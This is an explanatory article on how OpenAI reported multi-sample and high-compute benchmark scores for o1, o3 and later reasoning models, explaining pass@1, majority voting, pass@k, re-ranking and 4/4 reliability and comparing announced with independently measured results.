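# How OpenAI reported multi-sample and high-compute scores for o1 and o3

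## What did OpenAI report for o1, and what do the different scores measure?

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. That day it released only an early version, o1-preview, and a smaller model, o1-mini, but it published test results for all three alongside those of GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without such a chain.

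Scores for reasoning models like o1 depend heavily on inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. A tester can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it answer the same problem many times and combining the answers. OpenAI did both, and some of its figures for o1 come from one answer per problem, others from 64 or 1,000.

The two most important tests here are AIME and GPQA Diamond. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a US high-school exam with two papers of 15 problems each year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Rush and Ritter's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* reproduces a typical problem, which defines a sum over pairs of subsets and ends by asking for a remainder after division by 1,000. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four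 options.

### Four scores from the same samples

A sample is one complete, independent answer to a problem. Write p for the chance that a single sample is correct.

Pass@1 is p, the probability that a single attempt solves a problem, averaged over all the problems in a test. Testers often estimate p for each problem by drawing n samples and computing c/n, where c is the number of correct samples. The extra samples only reduce noise in the estimate. Testers don't combine them into one answer, so the score still describes a single attempt.

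For consensus@64 (cons@64, or majority vote), the tester draws 64 samples and submits the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. In symbols, the submitted answer is the y that maximises Σ 1[yᵢ = y], where the bracket is 1 if sample i gave the answer y and 0 otherwise. Despite the name "majority vote", the submitted answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

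Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. For one problem, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct. Pass@k is much more generous than a vote, because it assumes that someone or something can recognise the right answer among the samples.

Re-ranking, or best-of-n, uses a scoring function instead of a vote. The tester draws n samples, scores each one with the function, and submits the sample with the highest score. The function is often a second trained model, and it has no access to the answer key.

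Suppose a test has two problems. On the first, the model gives the right answer in 40% of samples, and its wrong answers are spread over a dozen values at 5% each. In 64 samples, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about 3, so the vote almost never fails. On the second, the right answer appears in 30% of samples, but one wrong answer appears in 50%. The right answer now gets about 19 votes on average and that wrong answer 32, so the vote is correct only about 3% of the time. The model's average pass@1 is 35%. The other three scores all use the same 64 samples per problem from that model. Consensus@64 is about 50%, because the vote almost always succeeds on the first problem and fails on the second. Pass@64 is practically 100%, because each right answer is almost certain to appear at least once. Re-ranking could score anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the scoring function.

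### The September 2024 results

In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the technical post behind the launch, an appendix gives pass@1 and consensus@64 side by side (all figures in %):

| Test | Score | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024 | consensus@64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | pass@1 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
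| GPQA Diamond | consensus@64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| GPQA biology | pass@1 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| GPQA biology | consensus@64 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| GPQA chemistry | pass@1 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| GPQA chemistry | consensus@64 | 43.0 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| GPQA physics | pass@1 | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| GPQA physics | consensus@64 | 68.6 | 89.5 | 94.2 |

The main text of the post has one more AIME figure for o1: 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15, from re-ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function. (The same passage puts GPT-4o at 12% "on average", which matches neither of its figures in the appendix.)

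Voting raised o1's score by 8.9 points on AIME and by less than one point on GPQA Diamond. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, the score was slightly lower with voting, at 68.4% compared with 69.2% for pass@1. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, reports that the test has 19 biology questions, 93 in chemistry and 86 in physics. The consensus score in biology is therefore 13 correct answers out of 19 and the pass@1 score is an average of 13.15, a difference of about a seventh of one question.

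Weighting OpenAI's subject scores by those question counts reproduces the printed overall figure for all three models at pass@1 and for GPT-4o at consensus, but not the consensus figures for o1-preview and o1. The subject scores for o1-preview come to 147 questions out of 198, or 74.2%, but OpenAI printed 78.3%. Those for o1 come to 155, or 78.3%, but OpenAI printed 78.0%. So the table probably contains an error, and voting probably raised o1-preview's score on GPQA Diamond by about one point rather than the apparent five. The cause of the discrepancy is unknown.

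### Why voting helped on AIME and barely on GPQA

With enough samples, the result of a vote on any one problem is nearly certain. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one tends to 1 if the model produces the right answer more often, and to 0 if it produces the wrong one more often. Voting accuracy over a whole test therefore tends to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal ceiling.

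A majority vote needs more samples to settle when the two most likely answers are closer in probability. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two probabilities, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples.

How much majority voting can raise a score depends on whether the model's wrong answers differ or repeat. AIME has a thousand possible answers and GPQA has four, so wrong answers can vary far less on GPQA. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight samples per problem from two sizes of the open model Qwen3 and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. With reasoning switched on, the chance was 19% to 26% on AIME and 74% to 77% on GPQA Diamond.

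OpenAI did not publish o1's individual answers, so nobody outside the company can run this check on o1, but its scores are consistent with the same pattern. On AIME, voting removed about a third of o1's single-attempt errors (8.9 points out of 25.6). On GPQA Diamond, it removed less than a twentieth, even with the corrected total. Althoubi also found that switching off reasoning in the same Qwen3 model made its errors scatter more on every test. This may partly explain why voting on GPQA Diamond raised GPT-4o's score by over five points and o1's by only about one, although the two models differ in many other ways.

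### Which score each lead claim rests on

OpenAI opened the post by claiming that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces, placed among the top 500 US students on AIME, and exceeded PhD-level accuracy on GPQA. Each claim uses a different scoring rule.

The "top 500" claim is based on the most computation. OpenAI explicitly tied it to the score of 13.9 out of 15, which took 1,000 samples per problem and a scoring function. On its o1-mini page of the same day, OpenAI (2024) reported 70.0% for that smaller model, "about 11/15 questions", and counted this as approximately top 500 too. o1 may therefore not have needed the extra samples and scoring function, since its single-sample average of 11.1 would also have qualified by that standard. The released model, o1-preview, would not have qualified, as it averaged 6.7 out of 15 in one attempt and got 8.5 with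 voting.

The GPQA claim holds at pass@1. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions, and OpenAI has since given the expert baseline on GPQA as 70%, against 77.3% for o1 and 73.3% for o1-preview. OpenAI was careful to add that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. (The benchmark has had little left to measure for some time; GPT-5.2 scored 92%.)

The Codeforces percentile comes from simulated contests in which the model could submit ten programs per problem. According to an appendix in OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the full set of tests. The measure is therefore similar to pass@10, with the contest's grader used to identify a correct program. Human contestants may also resubmit, so the rule favours the model less than it might seem to, but during a contest they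 see only the results of preliminary tests.

The product announcement gave less detail. In it, OpenAI (2024) wrote that GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad and that "the reasoning model scored 83%". Both numbers match the consensus@64 row for AIME, but the announcement doesn't mention voting and only links to the technical post. The 83% score belonged to "the next model update". The model that customers could select that day had scored 56.7% with consensus@64 and 44.6% in one attempt. In December, OpenAI used the 83.3% score as the baseline for o3.

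### The programming olympiad

Within the post, selection matters most visibly in the result from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training on programming, under the same rules as human contestants, which allowed ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. The system scored 213 out of 600 points, in the 49th percentile.

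*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how the system chose those submissions. It generated 10,000 candidate programs, per subtask according to the paper's description of the method but per problem according to its account of the contest. It ran them on test inputs the model had written and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, the public tests and the model-written tests. For each subtask, starting with the hardest, it submitted the best program from the top group.

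If OpenAI had submitted 50 candidates at random, the average score would have been 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. This is effectively a pass@k score. It shows that the samples included programs good enough for a gold medal, and the gap between 213 and 362 is the number of points lost by not knowing which ones they were.

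### What OpenAI disclosed, and the compute chart

OpenAI labelled its scores, at least in the technical post. According to the main chart's caption, solid bars show pass@1 and the shaded extension shows majority vote with 64 samples. The text gives the number of samples behind each AIME figure for o1. OpenAI also wrote that, unless otherwise specified, it had evaluated o1 "on the maximal test-time compute setting". This applies to the pass@1 scores too, so the 74.4% on AIME reflects a single attempt with the most reasoning that OpenAI's setting allowed.

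OpenAI did not report what that setting cost, either in dollars or in tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure and pay for a model's output. It also did not describe the scoring function behind the 93%. The o1-mini page has a chart of AIME score against inference cost, but it gives the cost only as a relative percentage. An outsider can work out only that 64 samples cost roughly 64 times as much as one sample at the same setting, and that 1,000 samples cost roughly 1,000 times as much, plus the cost of scoring them.

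ARC Prize runs a competition built on visual grid puzzles. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published a day after the launch, argued that once a system can use a variable amount of compute, no single score is objective, because each score is relative to the compute allowed. As a rough indication of the difference in scale, o1-preview took 70 hours on 400 public puzzles in ARC Prize's own test, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes.

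OpenAI published one pair of plots relating o1's AIME accuracy to compute. The first shows accuracy rising with the compute used for training, and the second with the compute used for answering. Both plots report pass@1, so the rise in the second comes from single attempts getting more accurate as the model uses more compute on each, presumably by reasoning for longer, and not from voting.

The horizontal axis is logarithmic and has no numbers on it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) pointed out that a straight line on such an axis means each further step in accuracy multiplies the compute required. Sampling a model thousands of times and counting any success (pass@k) produces much the same shape. Forethought guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but the chart offers little evidence either way.

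The researcher Hugh Zhang, working outside OpenAI, tried to reproduce the answering-time plot with o1-mini. That model is smaller than o1, so this is not a clean test of OpenAI's chart. His score with majority voting levelled off near 70%, no better than the 70.0% OpenAI reported for o1-mini on a single attempt. One possible reason is that OpenAI had fixed the amount of reasoning available to developers, as ARC Prize noted, and may have allowed more in its own tests.

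### Where voting stops helping, or hurts

Later research would predict a plateau like Zhang's. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper on sampling models up to 10,000 times per problem, found that majority voting and learned scoring functions both plateau beyond several hundred samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample (pass@k) keeps rising. Bay and Yearick found the same pattern in released data from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with 256 samples for each of 500 competition problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Majority voting reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely improved, while pass@k rose to 88%. More than half of the 45% came from problems that the model got right less than half the time, where the right answer still won because the errors were spread across different wrong answers.

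Voting across samples improves stronger models' scores less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an older result in which 40 samples raised Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on school-level word problems. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found a much smaller gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics, from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell slightly beyond 15 samples. This is weak evidence about vote counting, because Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead and tested Flash-Lite on only 250 problems.

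There is better evidence from GPQA Diamond that voting can lower accuracy. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question from two small models without special reasoning training and compared the vote with a single sample, question by question. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. These models are much weaker than o1, and their rates should not carry over to it. But a small rise in average accuracy, such as o1's on GPQA Diamond, can occur even if voting lowers accuracy on many questions.

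Re-ranking with a good scoring function can pick the right answer even when it isn't the most common one, which voting can't do. o1's jump on AIME from 83% with 64 votes to 93% with 1,000 re-ranked samples suggests that OpenAI's function did this on several problems. The 93% score also means that the right answer was among the 1,000 samples for at least 93% of the problems. OpenAI gave no consensus score for 1,000 samples, so we can't tell whether more voting alone would have closed part of the gap.

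## How were the o3 scores of December 2024 obtained, and did they hold up?

OpenAI announced o3 in a short livestream on December 20, 2024, with much less explanation of its scores than it had given for o1. Customers could not use o3 until April 2025, and the released model was different from the one tested in December. The released model scored within a few points of the December results on most tests, but far lower on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1.

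Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, presented most of the results. A transcript of the broadcast, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, records what the speakers said about settings:

| Test | o3 | Comparison given | Setting stated aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software tasks) | 71.7% | o1, over 20 points lower | none |
| Codeforces rating | 2727 | o1, 1891 | "most aggressive" high test-time compute |
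| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | o1, 83.3% | none |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | o1, 78% | none |
| FrontierMath | over 25% | all other models, under 2% | "aggressive" test-time settings |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 85%, as a human threshold | low and high compute |

FrontierMath is a set of hard, mostly private math problems with checkable answers, built by the research institute Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-1 is ARC Prize's set of visual grid puzzles, which test how well a solver adapts to new tasks.

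The charts suggest that the AIME and GPQA scores did not come from ordinary single attempts. A viewer could easily assume they did, because Chen mentioned heavy compute for two other tests but not for these.

### The baselines on the AIME and GPQA charts

Willison (2024) recorded the chart values in *Live blog* during the broadcast. The AIME chart showed 56.7% for o1-preview and 83.3% for o1, and the GPQA chart showed 78.3% for o1-preview and 78.0% for o1. All four are OpenAI's consensus@64 figures from September, not its lower pass@1 figures.

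OpenAI evidently reused September's consensus row in the December chart, because four figures match to the decimal. They include even the o1-preview figure on GPQA, which is probably an error and put o1-preview slightly ahead of o1 on the December chart.

If o3's bars followed the same rule, its scores of 96.7% on AIME and 87.7% on GPQA were also majority votes, over 64 samples or some other number. Otherwise, OpenAI compared single attempts by o3 with 64-sample votes by o1, which would have understated its new model's lead. That seems unlikely, though someone preparing the slides could have copied the wrong row. Later in the broadcast, the researcher Hongyu Ren said the solid bars on the AIME chart for o3-mini, a smaller model, showed pass@1 scores. So OpenAI was apparently still using its chart format from September, in which the solid part of a bar showed pass@1 and the shaded part showed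 voting. None of this proves that o3's own scores came from votes.

The AIME score is weak evidence that OpenAI did not average o3's results over many runs. A score of 96.7% is 29 of the year's 30 problems. A majority vote or a single run through the exam always produces a whole number of correct answers, while an average over many runs usually doesn't. In September, o1's pass@1 score worked out at 22.3 problems, while the consensus scores for o1 and o1-preview were exactly 25 and 17. GPT-4o's consensus score of 13.4% is an exception, because it isn't quite a whole number of problems. An average could also equal 29 by chance.

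If 96.7% did come from a single run, it is a noisy figure. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated runs of an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on AIME 2024, with individual runs scoring from 60.0% to 83.3%. Scores have less room to vary when a model solves nearly every problem, but each problem is still worth 3.3 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, o3's 87.7% on GPQA Diamond would be 173.6 correct answers out of 198, so it can't come from a single run or one vote per question on the full test. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or several votes, or used a slightly different set of questions. But o1's 78.0% isn't a whole number of questions either, and OpenAI labelled that score as consensus, so the fraction doesn't show which scoring rule OpenAI used for o3.

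### Codeforces

In the Codeforces chart, o1-preview had the same rating as in September, 1258, but o1's had risen from 1673 to 1891. OpenAI had released the finished o1 earlier in December, so it had probably tested the newer version on Codeforces and left the older AIME and GPQA figures in place.

In September, OpenAI had described simulated contests with up to ten submissions per problem. The day after the livestream, the Codeforces user raoxj wrote in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (2024) that this was the only detail they could find on the method. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), by the researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, described o3's Codeforces rating of 2727 as a consensus score over an undisclosed number of samples, but gave no source.

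Voting on programs is awkward because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The tester has to run them and group those whose outputs agree, as OpenAI did with o1-ioi at the programming olympiad. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published two months after the livestream, gives an early o3 checkpoint a rating of 2724, practically the same as the livestream's 2727. It attributes o3's results to general training, with no hand-crafted strategy for choosing among answers.

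That is evidence against an elaborate vote, but not against large numbers of samples. Saengja points out in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* that, in the paper's olympiad result, o3 scored 395.64 points within the limit of 50 submissions, while o1-ioi had needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach 362. Fifty submissions are still many more than one attempt. It is unclear what Chen's "most aggressive" setting added to the ten submissions allowed on Codeforces.

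### FrontierMath and the two-tone bar

OpenAI's FrontierMath chart showed o3 as a bar in two shades of blue. In *o3* (2024), a forum post responding to the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that the dark part ended at about 7% and noted that OpenAI had not explained the light part, which reached 25%. He guessed that the dark part was a single attempt and the light part was something like consensus@128. He later added that the light part was not pass@k.

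Others read the bar differently. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* interpreted the dark part as six tries per problem and the light part as the best of 1,000, apparently by analogy with ARC-AGI-1. Lambert, writing about OpenAI's charts in general, pointed readers to the September caption on solid and shaded bars. On all these readings, the 25% score took much more compute than the dark part, but none of them comes from OpenAI.

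This was harder to sort out because people used terms loosely, calling the exact figure, 25.2%, both "pass@1" and "majority vote". A majority vote produces one submitted answer per problem, so someone who treats the model and the vote as a single system can call the result pass@1, although it isn't pass@1 under the usual definition. Lambert made a similar mistake in the emailed version of his article, using "pass@" for majority voting, and corrected it online.

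OpenAI could run the test itself because it had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has access to all but 50 of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful setup around the model, more test-time compute or a different subset of the problems.

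Chance can't explain a gap that large. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post estimated a 95% range of roughly 20% to 30% for OpenAI's score, assuming 280 to 290 problems. The mix of problems could matter more. About a quarter were at olympiad or undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at early research level, so a subset with more of the easier problems would give a higher score.

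The 10% looks less like a large drop in performance if the dark part of the bar shows single attempts. In that case, the December model scored about 7% on single attempts, and the released model did slightly better on Epoch AI's test. The headline figure would then have fallen mainly because Epoch AI did not repeat OpenAI's high-compute setting. But this explanation depends on an unlabelled bar, a height estimated by eye and two different sets of problems.

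Errors in the benchmark also made both scores less reliable. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### ARC-AGI-1

The record is much better for ARC-AGI-1 because ARC Prize ran the test with OpenAI and published the number of samples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet, and on 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 with 6 samples per task and with 1,024. The table gives ARC Prize's figures, except for tokens per sample, which is total tokens divided by the number of tasks and by the number of samples per task.

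| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 | $26 | 1.3 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 | $4,560 | 13.8 |
| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 | $167 | not given |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 | $1,900 | not given |

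On the semi-private tasks, the larger run used about 172 times as much compute. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told viewers that this run had o3 "think longer". But the average sample was the same length in both runs, so the extra 11.8 points came from more samples and not from longer reasoning within each one. (The public tasks don't fit this pattern. There, samples in the larger run were half as long, and ARC Prize gives no reason.)

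o3 kept most of its lead over o1 when it used six samples instead of 1,024. The chart on the livestream showed o1 scoring 32% at its highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons within one attempt. With six samples, o3 scored more than twice as high, at a cost within the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard.

ARC Prize did not say how the samples became one answer. It speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, presumably with a second model judging them. Lambert disagreed in Interconnects, arguing that ordinary samples and a majority vote were enough. He divided an estimated cost of $5,000 per task by o1's price of $60 per million tokens and got about 80 million tokens, far too many for one chain of reasoning. Split across 1,024 samples, that was about 78,000 tokens each, which a model could plausibly write. ARC Prize's token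 counts later lowered the figure to about 55,000 tokens per sample.

The token counts fit 1,024 independent attempts, but they don't show whether the final answers came from a vote or from re-ranking, since either could follow the same samples. A vote would suit ARC because the answer to each task is a whole grid, so wrong answers can differ from one another in many ways, as they can on AIME. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post who repeated the majority-vote account called it a rumour, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

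The reported cost per task has changed twice without any change in the test. In December 2024, the published figure for the six-sample run was about $20. ARC Prize left the cost of the larger run out of its table, but readers estimated it from the chart at about $3,600. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. One row of its current table, for the public tasks with six samples, still seems to use those prices, because $167 per task works out at about $600 per million tokens. At that rate, the semi-private runs would have cost about $200 and $34,000 per task. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which lowered those costs to $26 and $4,560. None of these prices was for the model tested, so the token counts are a better guide to what o3 used.

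### The released model

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. The April scores below for AIME and GPQA come from a later OpenAI chart comparing o3 with the company's open models, and those for Codeforces and SWE-bench Verified come from The Pulse's *o3 and o4-mini performance in math and science*.

| Test | December 2024 | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 2727 | 2706 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 69.1% |
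| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 95.2%, with a Python interpreter |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% (Epoch AI) |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% with 6 samples, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium (ARC Prize) |

The AIME comparison favors the released model, which used a Python interpreter that makes the exam easier. OpenAI (2025) warned on its launch page against comparing scores obtained with and without tools.

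The ARC-AGI-1 retest comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium effort, o3 returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort, it returned answers for 37. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered tended to be the easier ones.

OpenAI acknowledged the differences at launch. In the broadcast, transcribed in Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, a researcher said the released o3 was "not as benchmark optimized" as the December version. OpenAI had made it cheaper to run and more useful in practice, so that people would wait less for answers, and the researcher expected "small disparities up and down". That fairly describes the differences on Codeforces, SWE-bench Verified and perhaps GPQA Diamond, but not the fall from 75.7% to 53%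 on ARC-AGI-1.

### More samples, a different model or a changed test?

ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 on the same semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set, so a changed test can't explain the difference in scores. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that it did not have the compute available to the December version. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but said it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark.

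Using fewer samples probably explains part of the drop too, but probably not all of it. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 added 11.8 points. For sampling alone to explain the fall to 53%, the first six samples would have had to add almost twice as much. That isn't impossible, since early samples often help most, but the new model and the lack of direct training on ARC tasks probably mattered as well.

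Voting probably doesn't explain all of the 4.4-point difference between o3's December and April scores on GPQA Diamond either. OpenAI ran the April tests at high reasoning effort. Voting had raised o1's score on this benchmark by at most one point. If it did no more for o3, it would explain less than a quarter of the difference, and the rest would have to come from the change of model or from longer reasoning in each attempt. Voting could explain more of the difference on AIME, where it had added nearly nine points to o1's score.

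On FrontierMath, the model, the compute and the set of problems all changed. The dark part of the bar suggests that compute accounts for most of the difference in scores. Confirming this would require running the December model once per problem on Epoch's test, but OpenAI never released that model.

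## How did the presentation change from o3-mini onward?

Within four months of the o3 livestream, OpenAI had largely replaced majority votes with single attempts in its launch results. It later began listing costs beside the scores. But a "single attempt" became a much looser measure over the same period, and can now mean anything from a few seconds of reasoning to several reasoning paths run in parallel.

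### o1 pro mode and four correct answers out of four

The first sign of a change came shortly before o3, when OpenAI launched o1 pro mode on December 5, 2024. This version of o1 used more compute per answer and was sold as part of a $200 monthly plan. The launch page had two sets of charts for AIME, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond. Romero's (2024) *OpenAI Announces o1 Model And ChatGPT Pro ($200/Mo)* reports that the first set showed pass@1. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI releases $200 ChatGPT Pro* gives AIME 2024 scores of 78% for o1 and 86% for pro mode. In the broadcast transcribed in GoTranscript's *OpenAI Launches O1 Model and ChatGPT Pro Tier (Full Transcript)*, a presenter conceded that the gains "may look small".

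The second set used a stricter rule, which OpenAI called "4/4 reliability" in *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly in all four attempts. On Codeforces, where contestants can submit several programs, each submission was the worst of four samples.

This rule lowers a score that majority voting would raise. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of solving it four times in a row, while a majority vote over 64 samples would be right almost every time. The size of the drop depends on how the model's failures are distributed across problems. A model that always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth also has a pass@1 of 90%, but its 4/4 score is 90% too. A model with a pass@1 of 90% could therefore have a 4/4 score anywhere from about 66% to 90%.

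OpenAI soon broke both rules. On December 5 it had a pass@1 score of 78% for the finished o1, but on December 20 it compared o3 with the 83.3% that o1 had scored by majority vote in September.

### o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The launch page mainly compared these settings. OpenAI (2025) claimed that o3-mini roughly matched o1-mini on AIME at low effort, matched o1 at medium and beat both at high.

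The AIME chart still included majority-vote scores. According to its caption, gray shaded regions show a majority vote with 64 samples, but the caption doesn't specify which bars have them. The page's alternative text, written for people who can't see the images, describes the bars for older models as gray and those for newer models as yellow, so the shading may have appeared only on the older models' bars. xAI, a rival developer, later cited this chart as a precedent for its own.

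The chart's alternative text gives o3-mini at high effort a score of 83.6% on AIME 2024. Other reports give a higher figure, so the text may describe an earlier version of the chart. The score is almost certainly not from voting, because 83.6% of 30 problems is 25.08, and one vote per problem would give a whole number. An average over repeated single attempts fits much better, and is consistent with the researcher Hongyu Ren's remark in December that the solid bars for o3-mini showed pass@1.

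At 83.6%, o3-mini would be more than five points ahead of o1's single-attempt score, but only 0.3 points ahead of its 64-sample vote. OpenAI's claim that o3-mini beat o1 holds in both cases, and beating the 64-sample vote is a surprisingly strong result for a small model answering once.

The FrontierMath results are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that o3-mini, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems "on the first attempt", including more than 28% of the hardest tier. It called these numbers provisional, and the chart above them showed results without tools. Epoch AI got 11% in its own test of o3-mini. It suggested the same possible reasons for the gap as it had for o3, including that OpenAI may have used a more powerful setup around the model.

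If "first attempt" has its usual meaning, OpenAI's score here came from one sample, so the number of samples doesn't explain why it differs from Epoch AI's. For o3, the difference could have come from OpenAI using many samples and Epoch AI using one. The software around the model could also matter a great deal. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software tasks, OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort scored 39% with an open-source harness (the software that gives a model its task and tools) and 61% with OpenAI's internal one.

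OpenAI promoted o3-mini as cost-effective but gave no cost or token count for any of these scores. It did report an average response time of 7.7 seconds at medium effort, compared with 10.16 seconds for o1-mini.

### o3 and o4-mini

By the time OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on April 16, 2025, it was putting voting scores in parentheses after the pass@1 scores. It reported that o4-mini, with a Python interpreter, scored "99.5% pass@1 (100% consensus@8)" on AIME 2025. The corresponding figures for o3 were 98.4% and 100%. In a note to the charts, OpenAI said it had tested all models at high reasoning effort.

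By then, voting across multiple answers could add at most half a point to o4-mini's score on this exam, because the model already got 99.5% of single attempts right. Voting had added nearly nine points to o1's AIME score the previous September.

The April page also had charts of score against cost, comparing o3 with o1, and o4-mini with o3-mini, on AIME and GPQA. OpenAI claimed that each new model did better than its predecessor at every cost on the 2025 AIME. These charts are more informative than a single bar because readers can compare two models at the same cost.

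The footnotes had become more detailed too. OpenAI averaged its scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, over five runs to reduce noise. The shaded bars for that test now marked runs in which a stronger model played the customer. On SWE-bench, a longer context limit raised o4-mini's score by about three points and o3's by less than one.

### What "one attempt" means for the pro models

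In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro and again reported first-try results. *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model* gives its scores as 93% on AIME 2024 and 85% on GPQA Diamond, against 90% and 81% for o3. But OpenAI had set o3 to medium effort for this comparison. At high effort, o3 had scored 83.3% on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's own tests, which would cut o3-pro's lead there from about four points to less than two. Even without multi-sample voting, a developer can make a gap look bigger by choosing the baseline's effort setting.

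OpenAI described o1-pro and o3-pro only as versions designed to think longer. It was more specific about GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. According to the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026), Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". This means the system works along several paths at once and returns one answer.

That makes pass@1 ambiguous. The model in the earlier two-problem example has a pass@1 of 35% and a consensus@64 of about 50%. Suppose a company sells a product that draws 64 samples from this model for every question and shows the customer only the most common answer. The product's pass@1 is the model's consensus@64, so a pass@1 of 35% or about 50% could be correct, depending on whether it measures the model or the product.

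The effect on 4/4 reliability is even larger. With success rates of 40% and 30% per sample, the model alone would get all four attempts right 2.6% of the time on the first problem and 0.8% on the second, an average of 1.7%. The product would still score about 50%, because its vote on each problem comes out the same way nearly every time. If o1 pro mode also combined samples internally, this would explain why OpenAI chose to highlight its reliability, but the launch page says only that the mode uses more compute.

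For GPT-5.5, OpenAI dealt with the ambiguity by giving Pro its own column. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* states that OpenAI ran its GPT models at "xhigh" effort, a setting above high, so the columns should mainly show what the parallel setting added (all figures in %):

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GeneBench (genetic data analysis) | 25.0 | 33.2 |
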